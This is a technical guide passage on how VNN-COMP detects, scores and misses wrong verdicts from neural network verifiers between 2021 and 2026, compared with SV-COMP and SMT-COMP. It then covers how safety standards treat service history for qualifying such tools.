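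Zhou and colleagues recommend updating the results for each new version of a verifier and adding new types of network as verifiers add support for them. If a verifier gains an attack that finds the planted counterexamples, they suggest training new networks against that attack. The tester should then repeat the seeded-fault experiment, because networks whose counterexamples are harder to find may also be harder to prove anything about, which would cause more timeouts and make the suite less sensitive to faults.

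## Using disagreements in VNN-COMP to find unsound verifiers

VNN-COMP provides evidence of wrong verdicts without a purpose-built test suite, because several verifiers run on the same instances each year. If one returns UNSAT and another returns SAT, at least one of them is wrong. Between 2021 and 2024 the organizers counted 964 results as wrong, although hundreds of these were correct verdicts in a badly formatted file. These counts can help a project choose a verifier, but only if it knows the rules that produced them.

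### How the competition runs and scores

Research groups and companies propose benchmarks in the spring. Each benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours. Competing teams choose their verifiers' settings before the final instances become public, and the organizers then run every verifier on rented cloud machines of roughly equal cost.

A typical benchmark consists of a trained classifier and a hundred images, and the task is to check whether the classifier is robust around each image. For most instances, nobody knows the correct verdict in advance, so the organizers have to use the verifiers' answers to work out which verifiers are wrong.

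Under the scoring rules in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024), a verifier earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero for a timeout or "unknown". When verifiers disagree, the one that returned SAT must supply its counterexample. The organizers then run the network on that input in onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and count the SAT as correct if and only if the input violates the property.

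The toy network with the constant −0.05 has counterexamples from s = −1 to s = −0.95. If verifier A returns UNSAT and verifier B returns SAT with s = −1, the replay gives y = −0.05, so B earns 10 points and A loses 150. If B submits s = −0.9 instead, the replay gives y = 0.05. B then loses 150 points although its verdict is right, and A earns 10 for a false UNSAT.

On each benchmark, the verifier with the most points scores 100, the others score proportionally, and a negative total counts as zero. The overall score is the sum across benchmarks. A verifier's wrong verdicts on one benchmark can therefore lower its overall score by at most 100, however many there are.

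Under this penalty, a verifier that guesses UNSAT gains points on average if the chance that someone refutes the guess is below 1 in 16. The threshold was 1 in 11 under the earlier penalty of 100 points.

### From comparing verdicts to replaying counterexamples

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the 2020 event as a friendly competition in which each team ran its own verifier and reported the results. In 2021 the organizers ran all the verifiers themselves for the first time and introduced the 100-point penalty. They did not yet require counterexamples, so they had none to replay when two verifiers disagreed.

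Bak and colleagues considered two ways to settle disagreements. Under majority voting, the verdict that most verifiers return counts as correct. Under the "odd-one-out" rule, a verdict counts as wrong only if a single verifier contradicts all the others. If each verdict comes from two or more verifiers, or if only two verifiers finish and they disagree, the instance doesn't count.

The published benchmark scores for 2021 use the odd-one-out rule. The choice of rule usually made little difference, but combined with how the organizers subtracted start-up time, it could decide whether ERAN or OVAL came third, so they awarded two third places. They called both rules imperfect because the verifier that disagrees may be the correct one. If four verifiers share a fault and a fifth finds a real counterexample, both rules mark the fifth as wrong.

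| Year | Penalty | Counterexample required | How the organizers settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −100 | No | Odd-one-out, with majority voting as an alternative |
| 2022 | −100 | Yes | SAT is correct exactly if its counterexample is valid |
| 2023 and 2024 | −150 | Yes | The same, with the outputs recomputed in onnxruntime |

The VNN-COMP 2022 rules place the burden of proof on the verifier that claims a violation (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*), and Kaulen and colleagues describe the same rule for 2025. People still sometimes describe the competition as deciding by majority vote, which is incorrect from 2022 on and, for 2021, describes an alternative calculation. The teams do vote on benchmarks, and since 2024 a benchmark has entered the regular track if at least half of the participants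 vote for it.

How the organizers replay counterexamples can affect the ranking. In 2023, a counterexample file was supposed to contain both the input and the network's output, but several verifiers left out the output or gave a wrong one. The organizers ignored the outputs in the files and computed their own. If they had penalized missing or wrong outputs, PyRAT's score would have fallen from 585.5 to 276.6 and its place from third to fifth.

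### Wrong results from 2021 to 2024

The reports give these totals for the scored benchmarks, except that the 2021 total includes one unscored benchmark:

| Year | Results counted as wrong | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Marabou 26, Debona 14, NNV 12, NeuralVerification.jl 5, Venus 1 | Left to a follow-up study |
| 2022 | CGDTest 41, VERAPAK 5, Marabou 1, α,β-CROWN 1 | α,β-CROWN: correct verdict, but no counterexample saved |
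| 2023 | NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35, α,β-CROWN 1 | NeuralSAT: misread constraints |
| 2024 | Marabou 403, NeuralSAT 281, CORA 101, nnenum 2 | NeuralSAT and CORA: output format |

The totals mix false UNSATs, false SATs and missing counterexamples, which have very different consequences for a safety case. Readers can often separate them using the scores for individual benchmarks.

In 2021, all 26 of Marabou's errors came from one benchmark, which had 60 instances on two digit classifiers with pooling layers. α,β-CROWN proved 53 of these instances and reported violations in the other seven. Marabou agreed on 34. Its remaining verdicts were apparently SAT on instances that other verifiers had proved, so they were probably false. NNV made the opposite error, apparently returning UNSAT on all 60 instances, including the seven violated ones.

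NNV's results on another benchmark, OVAL21, show the limits of the odd-one-out rule. NNV received credit for 16 proofs, while no other verifier received credit for more than 12. Judging by its score, NNV was also penalized for two errors. Those errors make its additional proofs suspect, but NNV kept the points for them because no group of verifiers contradicted them.

The 2021 organizers sent the results to the teams for review and reran some benchmarks afterwards, so the published counts may leave out errors that a team corrected at this stage.

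In 2022, the required counterexamples showed that CGDTest had often returned UNSAT on violated instances. CGDTest is a testing program from the University of Waterloo that uses gradient descent to look for an input that meets given constraints. Its description includes no method for proving that no such input exists. Even so, it received credit for 304 UNSAT verdicts and came fifth out of eleven. Many of these verdicts may well be correct, and the scoring doesn't depend on how a verifier reached them.

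α,β-CROWN received its only penalty that year because the competition version did not save a counterexample, not because of unsoundness. A later version fixed the problem.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* attributes all of NeuralSAT's penalties, in a footnote, to misread constraints in nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for database systems. But the detailed results show no NeuralSAT penalties on nn4sys. They show 35 on a traffic sign benchmark, where its score of −5,250 equals 35 penalties of −150 points each. The footnote probably names the wrong benchmark, though misread constraints may still explain the penalties.

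NNV received 27 of its penalties on a Collins Aerospace benchmark for estimating the remaining life of aircraft equipment. Other verifiers found counterexamples in exactly 27 of the 62 instances. NNV therefore either returned false UNSATs on these instances or supplied counterexamples that failed the replay. In 2024, after its developers began adapting the method to each benchmark, NNV solved all 62 instances of that year's version without a penalty.

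On an unscored object-detection benchmark, NNV received another 41 penalties although nobody found a valid counterexample. An UNSAT verdict is penalized only when someone finds a valid counterexample, so these penalties must have been for SAT verdicts without one. α,β-CROWN's one penalty was on the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu. Its 139 proofs there account for every instance that holds, so the penalty came from a violated instance.

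In 2024, NeuralSAT and the Technical University of Munich's CORA wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program expected, which accounts for 382 of the 787 penalties. NeuralSAT scored zero in the regular track even though, according to Brix and colleagues, it had identified both SAT and UNSAT instances correctly.

Marabou received 402 of its 403 penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark with 1,080 instances and two small text classifiers, each with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN decided every instance and found that the property holds in 421 and is violated in 659. Marabou was right on 300 of the instances that hold and 375 of those that are violated, so it could have been wrong on the other 121 and 284. At least 118 of its errors must therefore be false SATs, and at least 281 must be on violated instances, where it returned either a false UNSAT or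 an invalid counterexample. Frequent errors on both kinds of instance, with networks this small, would fit a fault in reading the property or writing the result better than a subtle error in the bounds.

Marabou's total on this benchmark was −53,550 points, which counted as zero. It still came third in the regular track.

The 2024 list also seems to have missed some errors. On a benchmark with 32 two-input networks, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA each received credit for 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples, while NeVer2 received credit for 23 proofs and nine counterexamples. At least eight instances must therefore have been credited as both proved and violated, so some of these results are wrong, yet none of the four verifiers lost points.

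The error more likely came from NeVer2. FastBATLLNN, a verifier built only for this type of network, had also returned 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples on the 2023 benchmark. With eight penalties, NeVer2 would have scored zero on the benchmark and dropped from sixth place to seventh. A project that relies on these results should therefore check the verdicts for individual instances as well as the list of penalties.

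### Marabou's perfect score on the vision transformers

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark with two small vision transformers that classify colour photographs. The property was robustness to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. To avoid trivial instances, the team removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a basic version of CROWN easily proved robust. It then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

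The first filter made the benchmark harder, but it also made a false UNSAT much harder to detect, because an attack had already failed to find any counterexamples that remained.

Only Marabou and α,β-CROWN have results on this benchmark. Marabou returned UNSAT on all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT on 79 and found no counterexamples, so Marabou gave the only verdict on the other 121. Because no verdicts contradicted each other, Marabou received 2,000 points and α,β-CROWN received 790.

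The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem after the competition. The transformers contain softmax functions, which turn scores into weights, and layers that multiply two computed values together. For these networks, Marabou computed bounds for the neurons and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi. If Gurobi returned "infeasible", Marabou reported that no counterexample existed. But Gurobi could return "infeasible" on problems where a counterexample was expected.

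The organizers added a note to the results but did not change the ranking. Marabou was second overall with 594.1 points, 100 of which came from this benchmark. Without those 100 points, it would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

The competition results do not show that any of the 200 verdicts was false. In 2024 α,β-CROWN proved 84 instances of the benchmark, and again nobody found a counterexample. The seriousness of the fault became clear only on SoundnessBench, where Marabou gave wrong verdicts on nearly all the transformer instances with planted counterexamples.

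It is also unclear from the reports whether anyone fixed the fault. Marabou did not enter the transformer benchmark in 2024. Brix and colleagues repeat the earlier statement that its developers were looking into the problem, and they list the same version of the program. This text may be left over from 2023, because Zhou and colleagues found that the two competition versions behave differently.

### What cross-checking can and cannot expose

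Under the replay rule, the outcome for a verifier A depends on what the others manage to find:

| Correct verdict | A returns | Other verifiers return | Outcome for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | UNSAT | At least one valid counterexample | Loses 150 points |
| Violated | UNSAT | Only timeouts | Earns 10 points |
| Violated | UNSAT | UNSAT | Earns 10 points |
| Violated | UNSAT | SAT, but with an invalid counterexample | Earns 10 points |
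| Holds | SAT | Any verdict | Loses 150 points, because the replay fails |
| Holds | UNSAT, from a faulty proof | Any verdict | Earns 10 points |

Replaying a counterexample can expose a false SAT without help from another verifier. A false UNSAT shows up only if another verifier finds a counterexample within the time limit and saves it correctly, so the number of false UNSATs found in the results is a lower bound. If other verifiers find counterexamples for a fifth of the instances that one verifier wrongly reports as UNSAT, five known errors would mean about 25 in total. Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably lowest on instances whose counterexamples are hard to find, which are also the instances where a project most needs the proof to be correct.

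In six of the 21 benchmarks with results in 2024, no verifier received credit for a counterexample, so the competition could not have exposed a false UNSAT. A program that printed UNSAT for every instance would have earned 2,000 points on the transformer benchmark, compared with 840 for α,β-CROWN. The same program would have failed badly on safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN found 659 counterexamples. An error-free record on safeNLP is therefore much better evidence of soundness than one on the transformer benchmark.

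Müller and colleagues describe a benchmark of large residual networks that was also filtered. The α,β-CROWN team had removed every image on which an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts succeeded. When the organizers ran the benchmark again in 2023, α,β-CROWN proved 69 instances and found only three counterexamples. Such filters suit the competition's main purpose of comparing speed and proving power, but they leave fewer opportunities to catch an unsound verifier.

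Agreement between verifiers is also weak evidence if they share code, as the auto_LiRPA bug showed for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In 2021, Debona was a modified copy of VeriNet, another entrant, and five of the twelve verifiers used Gurobi. Under majority voting, verifiers that share a faulty component could outvote a correct one. With replay, one valid counterexample refutes any number of UNSATs, but a false UNSAT goes undetected if the shared fault means that no verifier finds a counterexample.

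A project team can cross-check more thoroughly than the competition does by choosing a second verifier that shares no bounding library or solver with the first. It can also run several attacks for hours on every UNSAT result it plans to use as evidence, whereas a competition instance might allow only 100 seconds. Even if these checks find no contradiction, they don't prove that the verdict is correct.

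### Known answers in SV-COMP and SMT-COMP

Two older competitions rely less on the entrants to expose each other's errors. SV-COMP compares verifiers for ordinary software, mostly written in C or Java. Each task comes with an expected verdict, so a wrong claim that a program is safe loses points even if no other verifier finds the bug. Verifiers must also supply a witness with their verdict. A witness for a violation describes how to reach the error, while a witness for a proof can contain facts that help a separate program, called a validator, reconstruct the argument. A verdict generally earns full points only if a validator confirms the witness.

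SMT-COMP compares SMT solvers, and many of its formulas are known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Its main ranking sorts solvers by errors first, so a solver with one wrong answer in a division ranks below every solver with none, however many formulas it solves. In a separate track, solvers must supply the values that satisfy a formula, and another program checks them.

| | VNN-COMP 2024 | SV-COMP | SMT-COMP |
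|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | Counterexamples from the entrants | Expected verdict for each task | Known status for many formulas |
| Evidence for a violation or a satisfiable formula | Input, replayed | Witness, validated | Values, checked in a separate track |
| Evidence for a proof | None | Witness, validated | None in the main track |
| Cost of one wrong proof | 15 correct verdicts | 16 correct proofs | Rank below all error-free solvers |

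SV-COMP gives 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so the relative penalty is almost the same as in VNN-COMP. A false alarm loses 16 points, half the penalty for a wrong proof. VNN-COMP penalizes the two errors equally, although a false UNSAT is much more dangerous in certification. The larger difference is in the chance of detection, because a wrong proof in SV-COMP goes undetected only if the expected verdict is wrong too.

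The expected verdicts in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 exposed errors by PeSCo and ESBMC whether or not any other verifier solved those programs. VNN-COMP could also attach expected verdicts to instances with planted counterexamples or known proofs. The organizers' reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all list "more rigorous soundness evaluation" among the ideas for future competitions. For ordinary trained networks with unknown answers, the closest equivalent to an SV-COMP witness would be a proof that a separate program can check, such as those Marabou can produce for some networks.

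## Checking what the competition scores of 2025 and 2026 leave undetected

Since 2022, the organizers of VNN-COMP have settled disagreements by replaying counterexamples, so the number of errors they find depends on which counterexamples they accept as valid. In 2025 they applied two definitions of a valid counterexample to the same answers. They counted 62 wrong results in the regular track under one definition and 495 under the other.

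### Two scorings of the same answers

Some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that replayed them. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences between hardware and say they had not noticed the problem in earlier competitions. They therefore scored every verifier twice. The official ranking used zero tolerance, so a counterexample was valid only if the replay showed an exact violation. The second scoring also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

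| Verifier | Wrong results, zero tolerance | Wrong results, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Benchmark with the additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

Each verifier is credited with the same number of SAT verdicts under the looser rule as under zero tolerance. A counterexample that fell slightly short therefore apparently still earned its verifier 10 points under zero tolerance, but it could not refute another verifier's UNSAT verdict. All 433 additional errors under the looser rule are UNSAT verdicts that zero tolerance had counted as correct proofs.

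The choice changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place. A project team that looked only at the ranking would therefore not notice that the number of known errors had grown eightfold.

### Instances that counted as both proved and violated

The published totals are enough to reveal some of these contradictions. If the most proofs credited to any verifier on a benchmark and the most counterexamples credited to any verifier add up to more than the number of instances, some instances must have counted both ways:

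| Benchmark | Instances | Most proofs | Most counterexamples | Counted both ways, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | 50 | 18 (CORA) | 50 (α,β-CROWN) | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 190 (NNV) | 29 (α,β-CROWN) | 19 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 795 (SobolBox) | 647 (α,β-CROWN and PyRAT) | 362 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 97 (PyRAT) | 5 (three verifiers) | 2 |

Every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench is violated by design, yet scoring with zero tolerance credited CORA with 18 proofs and NeuralSAT with 12. CORA earned 180 points although every verdict it returned here was wrong. NeuralSAT's 12 false proofs and 30 valid counterexamples gave it a benchmark score of 84 out of 100. With the tolerance applied, both verifiers scored zero.

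CIFAR-100 tests classifiers of small colour photographs. NNV came first on it under zero tolerance, with 190 proofs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29 of the 200 instances. The second scoring counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. The other ten violated instances must be the ten on which NNV gave no verdict, which means that NNV returned UNSAT on all 171 instances for which nobody found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved only 100 of these, so a project should be cautious about the other 71.

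On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN decided every instance and proved 433. SobolBox reported 795 proofs, so at least 362 of them contradicted a counterexample. The second scoring counted 382 of the 795 (48%) as wrong.

This method finds only the contradictions that follow from the totals. If one verifier reported 60 proofs and another reported 30 counterexamples on the same 100 instances, they could still disagree on up to 30 instances. Finding these disagreements requires each verifier's verdicts on individual instances.

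### Which scoring was closer to the truth

The tolerance gave the right result on SoundnessBench, where the answers are known, but it can also make a correct proof count as an error. If the constant in the toy network is 0.0000005, the smallest output is also 0.0000005, so the property y > 0 holds. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, s = −1 counts as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly returned UNSAT would lose 150 points.

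PyRAT's two errors on MetaRoom may be of this kind. The benchmark tests whether an image classifier keeps its label when a camera moves slightly, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre. The limits for each pixel can therefore be very close together, so even a small tolerance on the inputs could noticeably enlarge the region. The published totals are not enough to tell whether PyRAT or the verifiers that reported violations were right.

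A likely explanation for many of the disputed safeNLP results is that the inputs lay just outside the permitted region. Attacks often end at the edge of that region, and the 32-bit number nearest to an upper limit of 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. An exact check against 0.1 rejects that input, even if the property fails by a wide margin there. Rounding in the network's output is unlikely to explain most of the disputed results. The networks are tiny, so their rounding errors should be small too, yet on 382 instances no verifier supplied a counterexample that passed the exact check.

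A tester can usually settle such a case by moving the input back inside the region and running the network again. If the property still fails, the UNSAT is false under either definition. If it now holds, the counterexample depended on the tolerance, and the instance needs the error analysis described earlier for near-boundary cases. Neither competition report mentions this step, so a project should do it before counting a disputed verdict for or against a verifier.

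### The compromise of 2026

The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that it would largely follow the procedures of the previous two or so years. The organizers did change how they validate counterexamples, though. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input region changes the problem, so that a property that holds can become violated. The new rule therefore treats inputs and outputs differently:

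| Submitted input | Output in the replay | SAT verdict | Contradicting UNSAT verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly inside the region | Exact violation | Earns 10 points | Lose 150 points |
| Exactly inside the region | Within 10⁻⁴ of a violation | Earns 10 points | Keep their 10 points |
| Outside the region | Any | Loses 150 points | Keep their 10 points |

The organizers also fixed the software versions for the replay and ran it on a CPU. This makes the result reproducible but, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't give borderline cases an answer that is valid on every machine.

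The scoring can still give credit for contradictory results on the same instance. On a new adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 is more than 50, at least one instance counted as both proved and violated, and no tool lost points for it.

The regular track of 2026 had 1,135 wrong results:

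| Verifier | Wrong results | Main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV and two newcomers, Bright and n2v, had no errors. Most of the other tools' errors are probably weak evidence about soundness. Agate received no credit for any SAT verdict, which is consistent with the bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

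NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP also look like a problem with counterexamples. In 2025 it had no errors on this benchmark under either scoring, and both reports list the same version of the program. The output tolerance became a hundred times looser in 2026, so the stricter check on inputs is the most likely cause. If all 86 results were real violations with inputs slightly outside the region, accepting them would have added about 97 points to NeuralSAT's overall score. It would then have finished third, ahead of PyRAT, instead of fourth.

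The rule gives developers a good reason to write their counterexamples precisely. But it means a project cannot compare error counts between years without checking how the rules changed.

### Clean records that mean little

Two benchmarks in 2025 had results from only one verifier, α,β-CROWN. On the traffic sign benchmark, it returned 43 counterexamples, which anyone can replay. On LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a drone controller, it returned 12 counterexamples and 68 proofs, but there were no results from other entrants to check the proofs against. In 2026, Vibecheck also reported 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples on LSNC-ReLU. This agreement is better evidence than the clean record of 2025, but it doesn't rule out a shared error.

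Several verifiers took part in three other 2025 benchmarks, NN4Sys, the vision transformers and YOLO (object detection), but none found a counterexample in any of them. SobolBox received credit for 107 proofs on NN4Sys. NNV received credit for 71 of the 72 YOLO instances, ten more than α,β-CROWN, and scored 100.

SobolBox is a useful control because its developer describes its UNSAT verdicts as unsound. It still scored 100 in both years on two benchmarks: LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, and TLLVerifyBench, which uses networks with a special two-level structure. These networks have four and two inputs respectively, so samples can cover the input region densely. The same approach failed badly on safeNLP, which has 30 inputs. Under zero tolerance, SobolBox was credited with more proofs than PyRAT in the 2025 regular track, 1,122 against 1,074. A project could therefore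 use SobolBox to judge a benchmark, since another verifier's full marks are weak evidence of soundness if SobolBox gets full marks too.

NNV's optional probabilistic method has a related problem. It uses conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to estimate a range that contains the output with a stated probability. On the toy network with the constant −0.05, counterexamples fill 2.5% of the region. A range guaranteed to contain 95% of outputs could leave out every counterexample and still be correct, so it does not justify an UNSAT result.

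This method may have caused NNV's false proofs on CIFAR-100, but neither report states which benchmarks it ran on. NNV's developers say that the method scales better to large networks. NNV also seems to have handled CIFAR-100 differently from TinyImageNet, a similar benchmark, since it reported 190 proofs on the first and none on the second. A project should check the scripts that the team submitted before attributing the errors to the method. In 2026, NNV had no errors on CIFAR-100, with 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

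The vision transformers produced another suspicious result in 2026. ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT did much worse on CIFAR-100, with 35 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 127, and on SAT ReLU, where it proved one of the 50 instances that hold. On the distribution-shift benchmark, ACT answered all 72 instances and was right on the 64 that hold but wrong on seven of the eight violated ones. A verifier that returns UNSAT whenever it fails to find a counterexample would produce this pattern, although some of the seven wrong answers could be SATs with invalid counterexamples.

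None of this proves that any of ACT's 200 transformer verdicts is false, but they resemble Marabou's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2023, and the competition still cannot check them. They also reduced α,β-CROWN's score for this benchmark to 61.5 points, because the rules measure every score against ACT's total.

α,β-CROWN's own record needs a different caution. It finds more counterexamples than any other verifier, with 1,082 in the 2025 regular track compared with 1,055 for NeuralSAT and 1,018 for PyRAT. If its attack misses a counterexample and its proof code then returns a false UNSAT, a weaker attack has to find what the strongest one missed. The competition's best entrant is therefore also the hardest for the others to check.

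### What the known answers in SAT ReLU reveal

In the SAT ReLU benchmark, made from logic formulas, 50 instances hold and 50 are violated. A tester can compare every result with these numbers:

| Verifier | 2025: proofs, counterexamples, wrong | 2026: proofs, counterexamples, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| CORA | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 49, 1 |
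| PyRAT | 9, 50, 0 | 39, 50, 0 |
| nnenum | 9, 35, 0 | 3, 28, 0 |
| NNV | 2, 16, 0 | 0, 50, 0 |
| SobolBox | 0, 10, 33 | 0, 49, 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 31, 34, 14 |

Vibecheck and Bright also solved all 100 instances in 2026. The leading verifiers' correct totals are good evidence that they read the files correctly and can combine two output conditions, as these networks require.

SobolBox made all 33 errors in 2025. They were probably SAT verdicts with invalid counterexamples, because if SobolBox had returned UNSAT freely, it would also have received credit on some of the 50 instances that hold, and it received none. For 2026, its developer added a separate search for benchmarks with binary inputs. This search never returns UNSAT, and the errors disappeared.

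SuperSimple's results are more worrying. It bounds the outputs once, without splitting, and a sound bound on either output alone cannot prove these instances. As noted earlier, bounding y₁ is no help when every clause has at least two terms. A proof through y₂ would need a lower bound above 0. For each variable a between 0 and 1, y₂ contains

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1).

The first term equals a, and the linear upper bound on the second term is also a. The lower bound on y₂ is therefore exactly 0, so the right answer is "unknown".

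If rounding lifts the computed bound on y₂ slightly above 0, or if the program accepts 0 as sufficient, the program returns UNSAT whether or not the formula can be satisfied. This would explain why SuperSimple had both 31 credited proofs and 14 errors, and it would mean that the 31 correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Ladner and colleagues do not give the cause, and SuperSimple might have combined the two outputs in some other way. A tester could check this by printing the bound for one of the wrong verdicts.

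### Entrants who write the tests

Nearly half of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 came from entrants or their close colleagues. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven, including SoundnessBench. The Stony Brook group that develops nnenum proposed three, and the CORA team and researchers from NeuralSAT's university each proposed one. According to the VNN-COMP website, the organizing committee for 2026 also includes developers of CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV.

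This arrangement makes sense because few people outside these teams can build a hard and correct benchmark, and a team that knows how verifiers fail can design better tests. But a team also knows what its own program does well. On SoundnessBench in 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 50 instances, NeuralSAT found them in 30, and the other verifiers found none. The proposers knew how the counterexamples were hidden, and everyone knew that every instance was violated, so the perfect score is little evidence about α,β-CROWN's proof code.

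Benchmark proposers supply a program that generates the final instances from a random seed, but teams can still tune their verifiers to the benchmark's design. In the 2026 timetable that Wooding published, new benchmarks were due on May 8 and the verifiers' final scripts on June 30, which left more than seven weeks for tuning.

Two results suggest that α,β-CROWN does not win because its team proposes so many of the benchmarks. With the tolerance, it scored the maximum of 1,600 in the 2025 regular track, so it was first or joint first on every benchmark, including the 12 that its team did not propose. In 2026, its only error in the regular track was on its own team's SoundnessBench. Five verifiers each received credit for 14 proofs on that benchmark, so the 2026 version no longer consists only of violated instances. α,β-CROWN decided 59 of the 60 instances correctly but lost first place to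 Vibecheck because of the error.

The team that proposes a benchmark influences what the competition can detect, and this may matter more than any advantage in points. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18%, to help identify unsound results, and those instances exposed NNV's false proofs. For the vision transformers, the same team removed almost all such instances, and both reports now warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

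Proposers can also shape a benchmark around one verifier without intending to favour it. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, who develops SuperSimple, selected instances for a new benchmark of robustly trained classifiers by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them. This gives a good range of difficulty for α,β-CROWN, but the same instances may all be hard for another verifier.

### Which plans the organizers carried out

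Kaulen and colleagues listed several ideas for future competitions at the end of their 2025 report. A comparison with the 2026 report shows that most of those concerning soundness are still plans:

| Plan from 2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on when a counterexample is valid | Carried out: exact inputs, fixed replay software |
| Use known answers as ground truth | Still a plan |
| Evaluate soundness more rigorously | Still a plan |
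| Reduce tuning to individual benchmarks | Still a plan |
| Require proofs for UNSAT verdicts | Still a long-term goal |

Scoring against known answers would be the easiest rule to apply, because the competition already includes instances that have them. This rule alone would have counted the 30 proofs credited on SoundnessBench in 2025 as errors, without needing any tolerance. The organizers would have to keep the labels private until the verifiers have run, which they did not do in 2025.

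Ladner and colleagues point to growing research on proofs for UNSAT verdicts, including work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking them. Requiring such proofs would exclude many current entrants at first, so a separate track, like SMT-COMP's for satisfying values, might be a practical start.

The organizers made two other changes in 2026 that help with validation. A new version of the specification language has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, which should reduce errors from misread properties. They also published the competition's evaluation platform, which anyone can run on their own server. A project can use it to run its chosen verifier on its own labelled instances and compare each verdict with the label, without waiting for the competition to adopt known answers.

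## Judging whether a competition record counts as service history

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN returned 1,493 UNSAT verdicts, and the organizers found no errors in them. A project might want to offer this record in place of some of its own tests. Safety standards accept past use as evidence only under conditions that competitions are not designed to meet.

### What the standards require of past use

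DO-178C covers service history in section 12.3.4, as one of several alternative ways to meet its objectives. It keeps the definition from its predecessor, DO-178B: an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records each failure. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, explain how to apply this definition. They wrote the handbook for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although it is not FAA policy. Under DO-178B, acceptance depends on six things:

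- control over the software's versions
- effective problem reporting
- a stable and mature product
- a relevant earlier environment
- the actual error rate
- the impact of any modifications

The handbook turns these into 88 questions about problem reporting, operation, computing environment and time.

Two accidents in the handbook show why the environment matters, because in each the earlier record came from different conditions. Ariane 5 reused an alignment function from Ariane 4 that kept running for 50 seconds because of a launch sequence no longer in use. The function caused a software exception in flight, which led to the rocket's self-destruction. The Patriot missile system's designers expected it to run for hours at a time, but at Dhahran it ran for days, its clock drifted, and it failed to intercept a missile.

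DO-330 has its own provision for tools in section 11.4, and Pothon describes how a user could apply it. The user first qualifies a tool at TQL-5, the least strict level, and keeps all the other verification activities. If the user later finds from the records that some of those activities never detect an error, they can propose dropping them and raising the tool to TQL-4. A neural network verifier could follow this route if, for example, tests of the on-board code never found a fault in networks it had proved robust.

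ISO 26262 calls its form of the service-history argument "increased confidence from use" and sets the conditions in clause 11.4.7 of Part 8. The earlier use must have had the same purpose and a comparable environment, the tool's specification must be unchanged, and the user must have collected data on malfunctions systematically. The argument is valid only for the version of the tool that produced the record. For tools that need the most confidence, the standard highly recommends this method at the two lower safety levels, ASIL A and B. At ASIL C and D, it only recommends this method and highly recommends validation by test.

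IEC 61508 uses "proven in use" for components that carry out a safety function (Part 2, clause 7.4.10), which a verifier does not do. The closest rule for tools is clause 7.4.4.6 of Part 3, which allows a suitable combination of successful past use and validation as evidence that a tool matches its documentation. This rule covers T3 tools, such as compilers, so it does not apply to a verifier in class T2, but it is a reasonable model. Annex D of Part 7 also gives conditions for statistical arguments about existing software, including an adequate way to detect any failure that occurs.

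### How regulators have treated such claims

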